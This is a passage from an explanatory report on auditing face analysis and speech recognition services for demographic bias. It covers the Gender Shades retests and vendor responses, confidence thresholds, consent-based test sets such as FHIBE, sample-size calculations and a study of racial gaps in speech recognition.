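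All five services still had their highest error rate on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, told a US House committee that even a gap of a few percentage points affects many people when a company analyses hundreds of millions of faces. At its new error rate, Microsoft's service would mislabel about 15,000 of every million photographs of darker-skinned women.

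### Did the audit cause the improvement?

Raji and Buolamwini concluded that Gender Shades had motivated the vendors to deal with the problem. The best evidence for this is Microsoft's June 2018 announcement, in which the company said its update addressed recent concerns about accuracy on darker skin and referred readers to Gender Shades. Its engineers had expanded the training data, collected more data by skin tone, gender and age, and revised the classifier. The company claimed to have cut error rates for darker-skinned people by up to 20 times. The retest roughly supports this, showing a 14-fold drop in the error rate for darker-skinned women.

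IBM's case is weaker. The company told Buolamwini that it had been working on its new service for nine months, so it started long before it received her results. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, said in MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* that the new model was not specifically a response to the paper. It was trained with half a million images, he said, and IBM had checked it against her benchmark. IBM released it 66 days after the December notice, compared with 189 days for Microsoft and 190 for Face++, which fits his account.

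Face++ is harder to interpret. It had the largest improvement on darker-skinned women, 30.4 points, but never replied to the auditors. Raji and Buolamwini searched only English-language sources for its public statements, so they may have missed something it said in China.

Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not named, did worse in 2018 than the vendors it had named. They are a doubtful comparison group, though, because nobody had tested them on these portraits in 2017. If Amazon's service had mislabelled 50% of darker-skinned women that year, its error rate would have fallen by 18.6 points by August 2018, slightly more than IBM's 17.7-point drop. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they can't say how fast the two companies had been improving. Kairos is especially doubtful because its chief executive had read Gender Shades and written about it.

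Darker-skinned women also gained more than any other subgroup. A targeted repair would produce this pattern, but a general improvement might produce much the same one, because the services already made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men. Gender Shades very probably affected what Microsoft worked on and what IBM checked before its release, but how many points of improvement it caused is unknown.

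### Tuning to a known benchmark

A vendor could also have improved its results on these portraits without improving its service much for anyone else. Raji and Buolamwini had not given the benchmark to any company before the retest, but a company could rebuild it from the published paper and the parliaments' websites, as the IBM-led team largely did for its recolouring experiment. A vendor could then tune to the benchmark without training on such photographs, by testing several versions of a model on it and releasing the one that does best.

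Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) retested several services on another set of faces in October 2019. In gender classification, the gap between groups was 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon, but 19.10 for Clarifai, which neither earlier audit had tested. Microsoft's improvement was therefore not limited to parliamentary portraits. Clarifai's result also fits the idea that vendors improve after auditors name them, although Clarifai, too, lacked an earlier measurement.

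The same retest found gaps of about 29 points in age estimation for both Microsoft and Amazon. The earlier audits had tested only gender labels, and the two companies may have fixed little else. If so, a customer who chose an age estimator based on the good gender results would have made a serious mistake.

### Answers below 99% confidence

IBM tested its new service and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. Most of the difference arises because IBM counted only labels with a confidence score above 99%, whereas the auditors counted whichever label had the higher score, however close the two were.

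IBM had assembled its own version of the benchmark, so the photographs also differed. That difference is unlikely to explain much, because the IBM-led team's August 2018 test used its own collection of the portraits without the 99% rule and gave 17.5%.

A rough calculation shows how much the 99% rule leaves out. In the auditors' test, IBM's service labelled 225 of the 271 darker-skinned women correctly and 46 incorrectly. Suppose that all 225 correct labels had scores above 99%. For the error rate among the remaining labels to be 3.46%, the number of wrong ones, x, would have to satisfy:

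x / (225 + x) = 0.0346, so x ≈ 8

The other 38 wrong labels would have to be excluded from the count. At least 14% of the women would then get no usable label, and more if some of the correct labels also had lower scores.

In face matching, a higher threshold reduces false matches but misses more true ones, while in gender classification it replaces some wrong answers with no answer. That can help if the customer's software can handle an unlabelled photograph sensibly, such as by asking the person. But the model itself is no better, and the people it misclassified most often may also be the ones most often left without an answer. In the 2017 test, Buolamwini and Gebru found that IBM's confidence was lowest for darker-skinned women, so a 99% threshold would have excluded them most often.

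In its *Note to Press* (2019), ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, called the repeat audit misleading because the audit ignored confidence scores. It cited IBM's 3.46% error rate as proof, wrongly comparing that figure with the first audit instead of the second. ITIF was right that a careful customer would use confidence scores. But the 3.46% covers only the photographs for which IBM's service reported the highest confidence, so a reader also needs to know how many were left out.

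### Faces the software did not find

Raji and Buolamwini's figures have a similar gap. If a service found no face in a photograph, they left that photograph out of both the error count and the total.

The published percentages suggest how much this mattered. Amazon's 31.37% and IBM's 16.97% correspond exactly to 85 and 46 errors among all 271 darker-skinned women. Microsoft's 1.52% does not correspond to any whole number of errors among 271. It does fit 4 errors among 263 or 264, which would mean that Microsoft's service failed to find a face in 7 or 8 of the portraits. Counting those as failures gives:

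(4 + 7) / 271 = 4.1% or (4 + 8) / 271 = 4.4%

This reconstruction assumes that the auditors used the same 271 portraits for every service. If the reconstruction is correct, Microsoft's failure rate for darker-skinned women was nearly three times the published error rate, but still far below the 2017 rate of 20.8%.

Leaving out undetected faces makes sense for studying the gender classifier alone, but it hides a failure that affects the person in front of the camera. Buolamwini became interested in the subject as a student because face-tracking software did not detect her face until she put on a white mask.

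### Members of Congress and arrest photos

The dispute over thresholds began a month before the retest, with a test of Amazon's face recognition rather than its gender classification. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service, to search for every member of Congress in a database of 25,000 arrest photos. Snow (2018) reports in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* that the software wrongly matched 28 members to photos of other people. The ACLU kept Amazon's default settings, and the test cost $12.33.

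Twenty-eight errors in 535 searches is a rate of 5.2% per search. The rate per comparison was tiny, because each search compared one politician with 25,000 arrest photos:

28 / (535 × 25,000) ≈ 2 in a million

A service can therefore be extremely accurate on a single pair of faces and still produce a false match in one in 20 searches. With a larger database and the same threshold, false matches would be more common.

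Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress. That works out to about 11 false matches among 107 members of colour (10%) and 17 among 428 White members (4%). Gizmodo misreported the 39% share of false matches as the error rate for non-white members. If the software had been equally likely to mismatch anyone, 11 or more of the 28 errors would fall on members of colour in only one or two of every 100 such tests. This is reasonable evidence of a disparity in this test, though its size is uncertain with only 28 errors.

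The cause is less clear. Amazon objected that the arrest photos were skewed, and a database that overrepresents people of colour does give a Black member of Congress more chances of a false match. The ACLU did not publish its database, so outsiders could not separate this effect from a weakness in the model. But police who search arrest photos may also have a skewed database, and the people they search for would then be exposed to the combined effect of the skew and any weakness in the model.

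Amazon objected mainly to the confidence threshold. In *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018), Matt Wood, who ran AI at Amazon's cloud division, confirmed that the default was 80% and said that it suited general uses but not public safety, for which Amazon recommended 99%. He added that police almost always used the software to narrow the field for a human reviewer. Amazon's advice had not been entirely consistent, since a spokesperson had just told reporters that the company guided police to use at least 95%, according to Route Fifty.

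Amazon also repeated the test with a face set 30 times larger and got no false matches at a 99% confidence threshold. This is strong evidence that the threshold matters, but Amazon did not report how many true matches the system missed at that threshold. The ACLU's test could not have measured this either, because the ACLU was looking only for members of Congress who matched someone else's arrest photo.

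### Amazon's objections to the repeat audit

After Raji and Buolamwini published their results in January 2019, Wood replied again, in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He correctly objected that gender classification is not face recognition, and ITIF made the same complaint about the press coverage.

A group of 26 researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and a former principal scientist at AWS, defended the audit. According to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*, they argued that the two functions can be related, directly or indirectly, and that bias in one is a reason for concern about the other. The evidence supports that concern, but not a much stronger claim.

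Wood also said that Amazon had significantly improved the service in November 2018, so the auditors had tested an outdated version. The small gender gap that Raji, Gebru and colleagues measured in October 2019 suggests that the service did improve. That does not make the August result wrong, because customers were using the tested version at the time, and few of them could have known about the problem.

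Amazon cited its own test on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups. The company found no significant difference in gender classification across the groups. In his post, Wood did not give error rates or the threshold used for this test. He also compared ethnic groups without reporting women and men separately, which could hide a disparity confined to African American women. The 26 researchers also objected to the use of ethnicity in place of skin type.

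Wood said that Amazon could not reproduce the audit's results and did not know what threshold the auditors had used. The auditors replied that the benchmark was available under licence, and that IBM and Microsoft, which could not license it, had obtained comparable results by following the paper's guidelines. Wood's objection about the threshold was fair, and the auditors could have avoided some of the argument by publishing results at several thresholds.

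### What if customers keep the default?

Amazon argued that a test should use the settings it recommends. This would be reasonable if customers followed the recommendation. In Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*, a spokesperson for the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon, one of the few police agencies known to use Rekognition, says, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." According to Biometric Update's *Specific issues in artificial intelligence and biometrics brought up by Amazon controversies*, two AWS representatives then supported the office's approach on Twitter before the company again insisted on a 99% threshold.

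A customer who sets no threshold may get the default, which the vendor chooses. Amazon could have made 99% the default for anyone searching a database of faces. A test at the default is therefore a fair test of what the vendor supplies to a customer who changes nothing, but not of a police force that uses 99%. The ACLU did not show what threshold police generally used.

Auditors should test both settings and publish the results separately. For gender classification, they should count the people in each subgroup who got a correct label, a wrong label, a label below the recommended confidence or no detected face. From these four counts, a reader could calculate the error rate as IBM did, as Raji and Buolamwini did, or with every failure included. For face matching, the test should include people who are in the database as well as people who are not, because otherwise a threshold high enough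 to reject every match would get a perfect score. The report should also give the version of the service and the date of the test.

When a service returns confidence scores, an auditor can test several thresholds by sending each photograph only once and applying the thresholds afterwards. This is impossible with services that return only a label, as Microsoft and Face++ did in 2017. To find out whether customers change the threshold, an auditor has to ask them.

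### What happened to the services

Raji and colleagues report that IBM removed face analysis from its public API in September 2019. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the face recognition market. Quartz's *Why IBM abandoned its facial recognition program* (2020) presents the decision partly as a reaction to the protests and partly as the end of a process that Gender Shades had started.

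Amazon and Microsoft restricted police use of their face recognition the same month. Amazon announced a one-year pause, which it extended indefinitely in 2021. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a federal law regulated it. Both companies continued to sell face recognition to other customers.

In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire its gender labels, which had done very badly in the first audit and very well in the second, along with labels for age, emotion, hair and makeup. New customers could no longer get these labels, and existing customers had a year to stop using them. Microsoft said that such labels could expose people to stereotyping and discrimination. It objected to the labeling itself, so a lower error rate would not have resolved its concern. Amazon still offers gender labels, with a confidence score for the customer to interpret.

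## Building a balanced test set with consent

Gender Shades and the repeat audit used portraits of politicians, who never agreed to take part in a test. An auditor who wants to know how well a service works on photos of older people, or on photos taken in dim rooms or with cheap phones, needs other pictures. The auditor can collect them from the internet, where photos of faces are free and plentiful, or pay people to provide them.

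IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset, released in January 2019, contained about a million photographs and was meant to help researchers make face recognition fairer. The pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where users had posted them under Creative Commons licences that let others reuse them. Such a licence covers the copyright in a picture, but the photographer can't consent on behalf of everyone in it. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) point out in *Saving Face* that neither the users nor the people in the pictures had agreed to inclusion in a face recognition dataset.

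For their October 2019 test of Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, Raji and colleagues built a set called CelebSET from an existing collection of celebrity photographs. It has 80 celebrities, 20 for each combination of skin tone (darker or lighter) and gender (male or female), with 10 smiling and 10 unsmiling pictures of each person. The celebrities had not agreed to this use, and the auditors had no practical way to ask them. Letting them opt out afterwards would have helped little, since most would never have learned that they were in the set.

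Balancing a test set also shifts the loss of privacy towards the people the audit is meant to protect. White people appeared in 82% of the labelled pictures in the source collection and Black people in 7%, so CelebSET had to use a much larger share of the pictures of Black celebrities to include equal numbers of each. Raji and colleagues write that a picture of a Black celebrity was twice as likely to end up in the test, but by their own counts the ratio was about 11 to 1. CelebSET took 800 of 29,613 pictures of Black people (2.7%) and 800 of 338,896 pictures of White people (0.24%).

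The harm to celebrities is probably small. *Saving Face* also describes a startup that signed a deal with Zimbabwe's government for access to millions of citizens' faces, partly through street and airport cameras. A company can defend such a deal as a way to improve accuracy on African faces, even though nobody asked the citizens for their consent.

### Casual Conversations

Facebook, now Meta, paid 3,011 actors in five US cities to appear in Casual Conversations, a set of 45,186 videos described in *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021). The actors agreed to the use of their likeness, talked about everyday topics for about a minute per video, and reported their own age and gender. Annotators added each person's apparent skin type and marked which videos had poor lighting.

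The researchers used the set to examine software that detects deepfakes, videos with a convincingly faked face. Facebook had run a competition for such detectors, and 4,945 of the test videos came from Casual Conversations, so the researchers could use its labels to compare the five winners across subgroups. All five had their lowest precision on people with type VI skin, the darkest on the Fitzpatrick scale, and four had their highest on type I. But all five did better on type IV than on the lighter types II and III, so chance or something else about the videos must also have affected the results.

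A second version, released in 2023, has 5,567 paid participants from seven countries. This addresses the most obvious objection to the original, that it covers only one country.

### How Sony AI built FHIBE

Sony AI tried to combine pay, explicit consent, worldwide recruitment and detailed labels in its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), published in *Nature* in November 2025. FHIBE has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people, who come from about 80 countries according to *Sony launches world’s first ethical bias benchmark for AI images* (Çıtak, 2025). Alice Xiang, who led the project, says in AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025) that developers who wanted to measure bias faced a catch-22 because they had to use datasets that other people had collected unethically.

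**Recruitment.** *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) gives most of the details. Sony looked at ten data suppliers, tried out six and hired four. The suppliers recruited adults, many of them crowdworkers, who do small paid jobs online. All the materials were in English, so participants had two attempts to answer two of three multiple-choice language questions correctly. Residents of mainland China, countries under US sanctions and four US states (California, Illinois, Texas and Washington) could not take part. The four states were probably excluded because their privacy laws make it legally risky to collect images of faces. If so, the test set is missing people from places where the law strongly protects such images.

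**Payment and cost.** Participants earned at least the minimum wage of the country they lived in. Collecting the images cost about $308,500, or $156 per person, which presumably includes the suppliers' charges. Quality checks, legal services and the data platform cost another $450,000. The total comes to about $383 per person, excluding the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. Scraping a million pictures from Flickr costs almost nothing by comparison, which helps explain why so many researchers did it.

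Each participant signed a consent form and learned beforehand that their pictures and personal details would be public. The invitation also named possible misuses, such as deepfakes and fake dating profiles. Participants can withdraw later and keep their pay. Sony gives itself 30 days to handle a withdrawal request, after which it replaces the pictures, releases a new version of the test set and emails all users to tell them to delete the old one. It can't undo studies or software that already used the pictures, and it can do little about users who keep the old version.

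Strangers in the background of the photos had not consented, so Sony removed them. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) describes the method, inpainting, which uses software to replace them with plausible scenery rather than a blur.

**Labels.** Participants reported their age, pronouns, ancestry, nationality and details such as hairstyle and skin tone. They also described the weather, lighting and setting of each picture. The camera's data file supplied its model, shutter speed and other settings. Annotators marked the position of the head, drew a box around the face and outlined the body.

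The suppliers and Sony's specialists both inspected the pictures. Automated checks confirmed most of the technical requirements, such as a camera of at least 8 megapixels, and a reverse image search looked for pictures copied from the web. Checkers could add their own labels for visible attributes such as hairstyle when they disagreed with the participant, but they had to rely on what participants reported for age and pronouns.

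FHIBE has 1,711 main subjects and 417 secondary subjects, who appear next to someone else, but only 1,981 people in total, so 147 people apparently appear in both roles. Because the same person can have two identity numbers, a service that correctly matched two pictures of that person under different numbers would seem to have made a false match. Hutiri and Hoag recommend leaving out pictures with two people when testing face matching.

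### What FHIBE found, and what it may not test

The FHIBE team tested openly available models instead of commercial APIs, on tasks that included finding faces, matching them and answering questions about pictures. Some models were less accurate for people who use she/her pronouns, which the team traced to the greater variety of their hairstyles. The team also asked leading questions of BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images. When asked what crime a person had committed, it gave toxic answers more often about people of African or Asian ancestry, people with darker skin and people who use he/him pronouns. This is a real weakness, but few customers would ask a product such a question, so the results don't show how often the problem would arise in ordinary use.

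*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tests each model on more than 100,000 pairs of images and questions, using more realistic questions about real faces in hiring, law and healthcare. Often the only sound response is to decline, because nobody can read qualifications or illness from a face. The weakest model still answered 99% of the questions that could not be answered from its input. Auditors should include such questions, because a model that guesses equally badly for every subgroup has no error gap but is still unfit for use.

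FHIBE's terms of use rule out some tests that readers of the earlier audits might want. Users may not train ordinary AI models on the pictures, which protects the participants, and they may not predict a participant's gender or race. They also may not use FHIBE to evaluate software for biometric categorisation, emotion recognition or law enforcement (including police face recognition), or certain high-risk software for work, education and immigration. Gender classification is a form of biometric categorisation, so users may not repeat Gender Shades on FHIBE.

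Xiang told AIhub that Sony did not want the data used to train race or gender classifiers. The ban on training already prevents that. The ban on evaluation also stops auditors from using this test set on some of the products in which errors do the most damage. Sony may have promised participants that their faces would not help such products in any way, even by making them more accurate. An auditor who wants to test these products has to recruit people who agree to that purpose.

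### Choosing the groups and the labels

The subgroups an auditor should compare depend on the task. In the CelebSET test, Amazon's smile detector was 9.75 points more accurate for darker-skinned women, its best group, than for lighter-skinned men, its worst, which reverses the usual pattern. Microsoft's largest gap in face detection, 4.25 points, was between lighter-skinned and darker-skinned men. An auditor who looked only for the pattern in Gender Shades would have missed both gaps.

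Any attribute left out of the balancing can still distort the results. CelebSET had equal numbers by skin type and gender, but the lighter-skinned women were 32 years old on average and the darker-skinned men 41. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that a difference between these two groups could be an effect of age. They also mention that a face check had locked transgender Uber drivers out of their accounts. The well-known test sets barely cover transgender people. In the first Casual Conversations set, only about three participants (0.1%) gave their gender as "other". FHIBE and Casual Conversations exclude children. Xiang said that including them would have made FHIBE more useful but raised difficult questions about privacy and rights.

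The auditor must then decide who assigns the label for each attribute. People know their own age and pronouns better than anyone who looks at their picture. *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022) contrasts the self-reported labels in Casual Conversations with those in other sets, such as UTKFaces, whose 24,108 pictures have labels for "apparent" age, race and gender. Apparent labels record how a person looks to someone else, so they suit a study of treatment based on appearance. Self-reports suit a study of how a service treats women or older people, and they also let the auditor count the people whom both the annotator and the software misclassify because of their looks.

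FHIBE records participants' self-reported pronouns instead of their sex or gender identity. Xiang explains that people usually disclose their pronouns in public, so the label reveals less about them. Pronouns are only a rough guide to gender. Revealing them is also risky in some countries, so participants could decline to answer.

Skin tone is harder to record because it can look different in a photograph. Someone with a summer tan in a dark room has a usual skin tone, a current one and another in the photograph. FHIBE records both the "natural" and the "apparent" tone, which lets an auditor separate differences between people from differences in lighting. Software could also measure skin colour from the pixels, as IBM's did for Diversity in Faces, but lighting affects that measurement too. A colour meter held against the skin would avoid the problem, but it requires meeting every participant.

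### Fitzpatrick or Monk?

Casual Conversations labelled skin tone with the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, as Gender Shades had. Eight annotators voted on each person, and uncertain votes counted half. The annotators looked at frames from several videos of each person, usually in different lighting, which should make the labels more reliable than a judgement from one portrait. Hazirbas and colleagues acknowledge that the scale has only one type for black skin, so it can't reveal differences among people with very dark skin.

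The main alternative is the ten-shade Monk Skin Tone scale by the sociologist Ellis Monk, which Google released in 2022 to cover a wider range of skin tones. In *Skin Deep* (2023), annotators used both scales, and the two sets of ratings broadly agreed. For a simple comparison of lighter and darker skin, the choice of scale therefore probably matters less than the debate about it suggests.

Even on a scale with more shades, annotators can disagree because they are judging different things. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) reports that photographers tended to judge the skin tone in the image, while some dermatologists tried to estimate the tone of skin not exposed to the sun. Each group had followed its training, so adding more annotators would not have removed the disagreement, and the instructions have to state which tone the auditor wants. *Skin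 Deep* also found signs that an annotator's own skin tone affects the ratings, which is a good reason to recruit varied annotators and record who they are. The example set that accompanies the Monk scale shows only 19 people, so it can help train annotators but is far too small for an audit.

Recording each participant's shade on the ten-shade Monk scale is safer than using a scale with fewer steps, even though each step needs its own participants. An auditor can merge the ten shades into three bands after the test, but splitting a band such as "darker" into finer shades would mean labelling everyone again.

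### Lighting, hair and cameras

A nuisance condition is anything besides group membership that changes the error rate, such as lighting, pose, camera or hairstyle. If it differs between subgroups, it can create or hide a gap in error rates. An auditor can hold it fixed, by photographing everyone in the same room with the same camera, or let it vary and record it.

Fixing a condition makes the comparison cleaner, but the results then apply only to that condition. In FHIBE, conditions vary because people used their own cameras and chose their own settings, so auditors have to use the labels to separate the effects afterwards. A smaller version of Casual Conversations offers a useful compromise for lighting. It has two videos of each person, one dark and one bright where possible, so auditors can compare the same person in both kinds of light. Not everyone had a dark video, so only 37.3% of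 the 6,022 videos are dark.

Other researchers build a separate test for one condition. *What is a Goldilocks Face Verification Test Set?* (2024) introduces two such sets for face matching, one for facial hair and one for under- or overexposed faces. In *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), the researchers first confirmed that face matching was less accurate for women than for men, among both African Americans and White people. They then selected pictures in which hair left about the same amount of the face visible for both genders, and the gap largely disappeared.

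Comparing matched photos gives strong evidence about the cause of a gap but a poor estimate of what women experience, because real customers do not arrive with matched hairstyles. The auditor should report the gap before and after matching. Exposure needs particular care because, if a camera tends to underexpose darker skin, discarding underexposed pictures would remove part of the failure the auditor is trying to detect.

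### How many people per subgroup?

Suppose a service has an error rate of about 10% for some subgroup, and an auditor wants to measure it to within 3 percentage points at 95% confidence. The number of people needed is:

n = 1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.03² = 384.2, so 385 people

Telling a 10% error rate in one subgroup from a 5% rate in another takes slightly more. With an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the formula from Singh and colleagues gives, for two subgroups of equal size:

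n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.05² = 431.2, so 432 people in each

If a vendor claims a 5% error rate and the true rate is 10%, auditors would need to test only about 185 people to detect the difference, because the claimed figure has no sampling error.

These totals are manageable for one attribute. They grow quickly when the auditor crosses several and wants 432 people in every combination:

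| Attributes | Subgroups | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 genders | 2 | 864 |
| 2 genders × 3 skin tone bands | 6 | 2,592 |
| 2 genders × 3 skin tone bands × 5 age bands | 30 | 12,960 |
| 2 genders × 3 skin tone bands × 5 age bands × 5 regions of ancestry | 150 | 64,800 |

Lighting and camera do not belong in this table, because the same person can be photographed under two lamps or with two phones. Varying them requires more pictures but not more people.

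Sony planned FHIBE around 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry. Recruiting 432 people for each would take 21,600 participants, about 11 times FHIBE's 1,981, and the pictures alone would cost about $3.4 million at FHIBE's price per person. If the 1,981 were spread evenly, each combination would have about 40 people. If a model failed on 4 of those 40, the 95% Wilson interval for its error rate would run from 4% to 23%. An auditor comparing two groups of that size could reliably detect only a very large difference in error rates, roughly 5% against 27%.

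Gaps as large as those in Gender Shades would still show up. FHIBE is also large enough for comparisons on a single attribute. It has about 990 people in each of the two main pronoun groups, enough to distinguish a 5% error rate from one of about 8%. It is weaker for comparisons on combinations of attributes, and the actual group sizes are less even than this calculation assumes. Hutiri and Hoag report too many younger people and too few older ones, so the intervals for older people are even wider.

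The Bonferroni correction for 50 comparisons changes the 1.96 in the second formula to 3.29, which raises the number of people per subgroup from 432 to 939.

Taking more pictures of the same people looks like a cheap solution. CelebSET has 400 pictures per subgroup, apparently enough to measure a 10% error rate within 3 points. But those 400 pictures show only 20 people, and a service that gets one picture of a person wrong is more likely to get the next one wrong too. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of pictures by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of pictures per person and ρ is the correlation between the errors on one person's pictures. If ρ were 0.2, the calculation would be:

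400 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) = 83

The 400 pictures would then give about as much information as one picture each of 83 people, and the margin of error would be more than 6 points instead of 3. If ρ were 1, they would give only as much information as 20 such pictures. A published audit should therefore report the number of people as well as the number of pictures.

### Publishing or withholding the pictures

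Other researchers can repeat an audit only if they can get the test set. But vendors can get it too, and they may tune their services to it. Researchers already had to consider this possibility when they repeated the Gender Shades audit. Raji and colleagues regarded the risk as inevitable for CelebSET because its source pictures were already on the internet.

The damage can happen without any intention to cheat. *What is a Goldilocks Face Verification Test Set?* examined face matching models that had trained on some of the people in the test. After the researchers removed these people from the training data, the average accuracy of all four methods fell. An auditor with black-box access cannot check the training data for such overlaps.

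The terms of use for Casual Conversations and FHIBE allow evaluation and forbid ordinary training, but the companies that released them can't easily detect violations. Permitted uses also tend to grow. Seven months after the release of Casual Conversations, *Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2021) added transcripts of what the actors had said and described training new models as one possible use. The paper also grouped speakers by skin tone, because that was the label available, in the hope that it would correlate with whatever affects speech recognition. This makes skin tone a weak substitute for asking people about their dialect.

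Withholding the pictures protects the participants better and keeps the test useful for longer, but outsiders then have to trust the result, as they had to when Amazon cited its own test of 12,000 images. No auditor of a commercial API can withhold the pictures completely, because every query sends one to the vendor. The vendor doesn't receive the correct labels, but it could add its own. The auditor should therefore tell participants before they sign that their faces will go to the companies under test, and should check how long each company keeps what customers send.

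A sensible compromise is to publish the collection method, a summary of the labels and a sample of the pictures, and to hold back the pictures of everyone else for later audits. A milder form of control is registration, as with FHIBE, whose users must give their name and purpose so that Sony can tell them when participants withdraw. In October 2026 Sony moved the set to Mozilla Data Collective, a data-sharing platform. Under Sony's *Website Terms of Use* (2026), the earlier licences have ended, and anyone who downloaded FHIBE before the move must delete it and get a new copy.

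When someone withdraws and Sony replaces their pictures, an auditor's retest uses a slightly different set from the original test, which makes the two error rates harder to compare. If only a few people leave, the effect on the overall error rate will be negligible, but losing 3 of the 40 people in a small subgroup could shift its rate by several points. An auditor who stores the result for each picture can recalculate the old error rate for only the people who remain, as long as the licence and the consent form allow results to be kept after the pictures are deleted.

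### Who volunteers

Everyone in FHIBE could read English, had access to a digital camera, knew about online piecework and was willing to have their face in a public dataset. Many people in the countries it covers meet none of these conditions. The actors in the first Casual Conversations set were comfortable on camera and lived in or near one of five American cities. Both sets are far more varied than the portraits from six parliaments, but neither is a random sample of any population.

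Reweighting can correct for having too many young people, but it assumes that the older people who took part resemble those who didn't. A 65-year-old who does crowdwork in English may well have a better phone and more practice at taking pictures than other people that age. If older participants differ from their peers in this way more than younger participants do, the test will understate the gap between age groups.

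FHIBE's participants also chose which pictures to submit, and Sony rejected blurry ones. Error rates are therefore likely to be lower on FHIBE than in products that have to process any picture they receive, though it's hard to know by how much or whether the difference is the same for every subgroup.

A finding that a model fails on particular participants still stands, since those failures are real and other people will resemble those participants. A good result deserves much less confidence. Raji and colleagues therefore argue that an audit can justify stopping a product but is never enough to justify approving one. Auditors can at least test how much recruitment matters by recruiting a second, smaller group another way, such as in person and in a local language, and comparing the model's error rates for that group with those for the online volunteers.

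## Speech recognition tested on Black and white speakers

For the best-known audit of commercial speech recognition, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues avoided the cost of recruiting volunteers by reusing interviews that linguists had recorded. They sent the recordings to services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, or about 35 and 19 errors per 100 words. But the linguists had interviewed the two groups in different parts of the country and partly with different equipment, which could account for some of the gap.

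### Matching the interviews

The 73 Black speakers came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a public collection of interviews. They lived in Washington, DC; Rochester, New York; and Princeville, a rural, almost entirely Black community in North Carolina. To varying degrees they spoke African American English, a dialect with its own regular pronunciation and grammar. A speaker may say "tes'" for "test" or "he a pastor" for "he's a pastor". The 42 white speakers came from a similar collection, Voices of California, and lived in Sacramento or rural Humboldt County.

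Some of the services could not process long files, so the auditors cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee spoke. They then matched snippets from Black and white speakers by age, gender and snippet length, because age and gender also affect accuracy. To do this, they used a statistical model to estimate how likely each snippet was to come from a Black speaker, given those three variables. They paired snippets from the two groups only if the estimates were almost identical, and dropped the rest. This left 2,141 snippets per group, 19.8 hours in total. The matching could not balance factors outside the model, such as region or microphone.

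### One transcript through the formula

The word error rate compares a service's output with a reference transcript, a human record of what the person said:

word error rate = (substituted + deleted + inserted words) / words actually spoken

One of the CORAAL snippets from Princeville reads, "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name". Suppose a service returned "well at the time it was in Carolina Enterprise but it changed names". It would have substituted two words ("the" for "that" and "names" for "name"), deleted one ("done") and inserted one ("in"). The speaker said 13 words, so the result is:

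(2 + 1 + 1) / 13 = 0.31

The reference transcript affects this number as much as the service's output does. If the human transcriber had "corrected" the last word to "names", the service would have one fewer error, and a service that correctly returned "name" would have one more. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues, 2025), a review of 44 papers, warns that annotators who don't know the dialect may mislabel its forms.

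Koenecke and colleagues also had to decide which differences should count as errors. They changed "aks" to "ask", since no service uses the spelling "aks", and removed swear words and fillers such as "um", which the services handle differently. Human transcribers had marked some words as unintelligible in 16% of the CORAAL snippets and 11% of the Californian ones. Leaving out these snippets made almost no difference to the results.

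The formula gives every error the same weight. If a speaker says "on the on the rise" and the service returns "on the rise", the word error rate is 2/5, or 40%, although the meaning is intact. Dropping "not" from a ten-word sentence can reverse its meaning but would add only 10 percentage points.

### The results

All five services did worse on Black speakers. Microsoft had the lowest error rates, 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, and Apple had the highest, 45% and 23%. Apple's service transcribed speech as it arrived instead of processing the whole snippet first, which may partly explain its poor results. The average error rate across the five services was 41% for Black men, 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women.

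The average error rate was less than twice as high for Black speakers as for white speakers, but their transcripts were unusable 14 times as often. Koenecke and colleagues counted a transcript as unusable if its word error rate was above 50%, which was true of 23% of the Black speakers' snippets and 1.6% of the white speakers'.

Chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap of 16 percentage points. The published standard errors are 0.6 percentage points or less. They are probably too small, because each speaker contributed dozens of snippets, but even if tripled they would be much smaller than the gap.

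### Looking for the cause from outside

Researchers studying gender classifiers had altered photographs of faces to look for causes. Koenecke and colleagues instead looked for words that both Black and white speakers had said. At the time, a speech recognition system typically had an acoustic model, which identifies likely sounds in the audio, and a language model, which estimates which words are likely to follow one another. The auditors could see neither model, so they tested indirectly whether each could explain the gap between the two groups.

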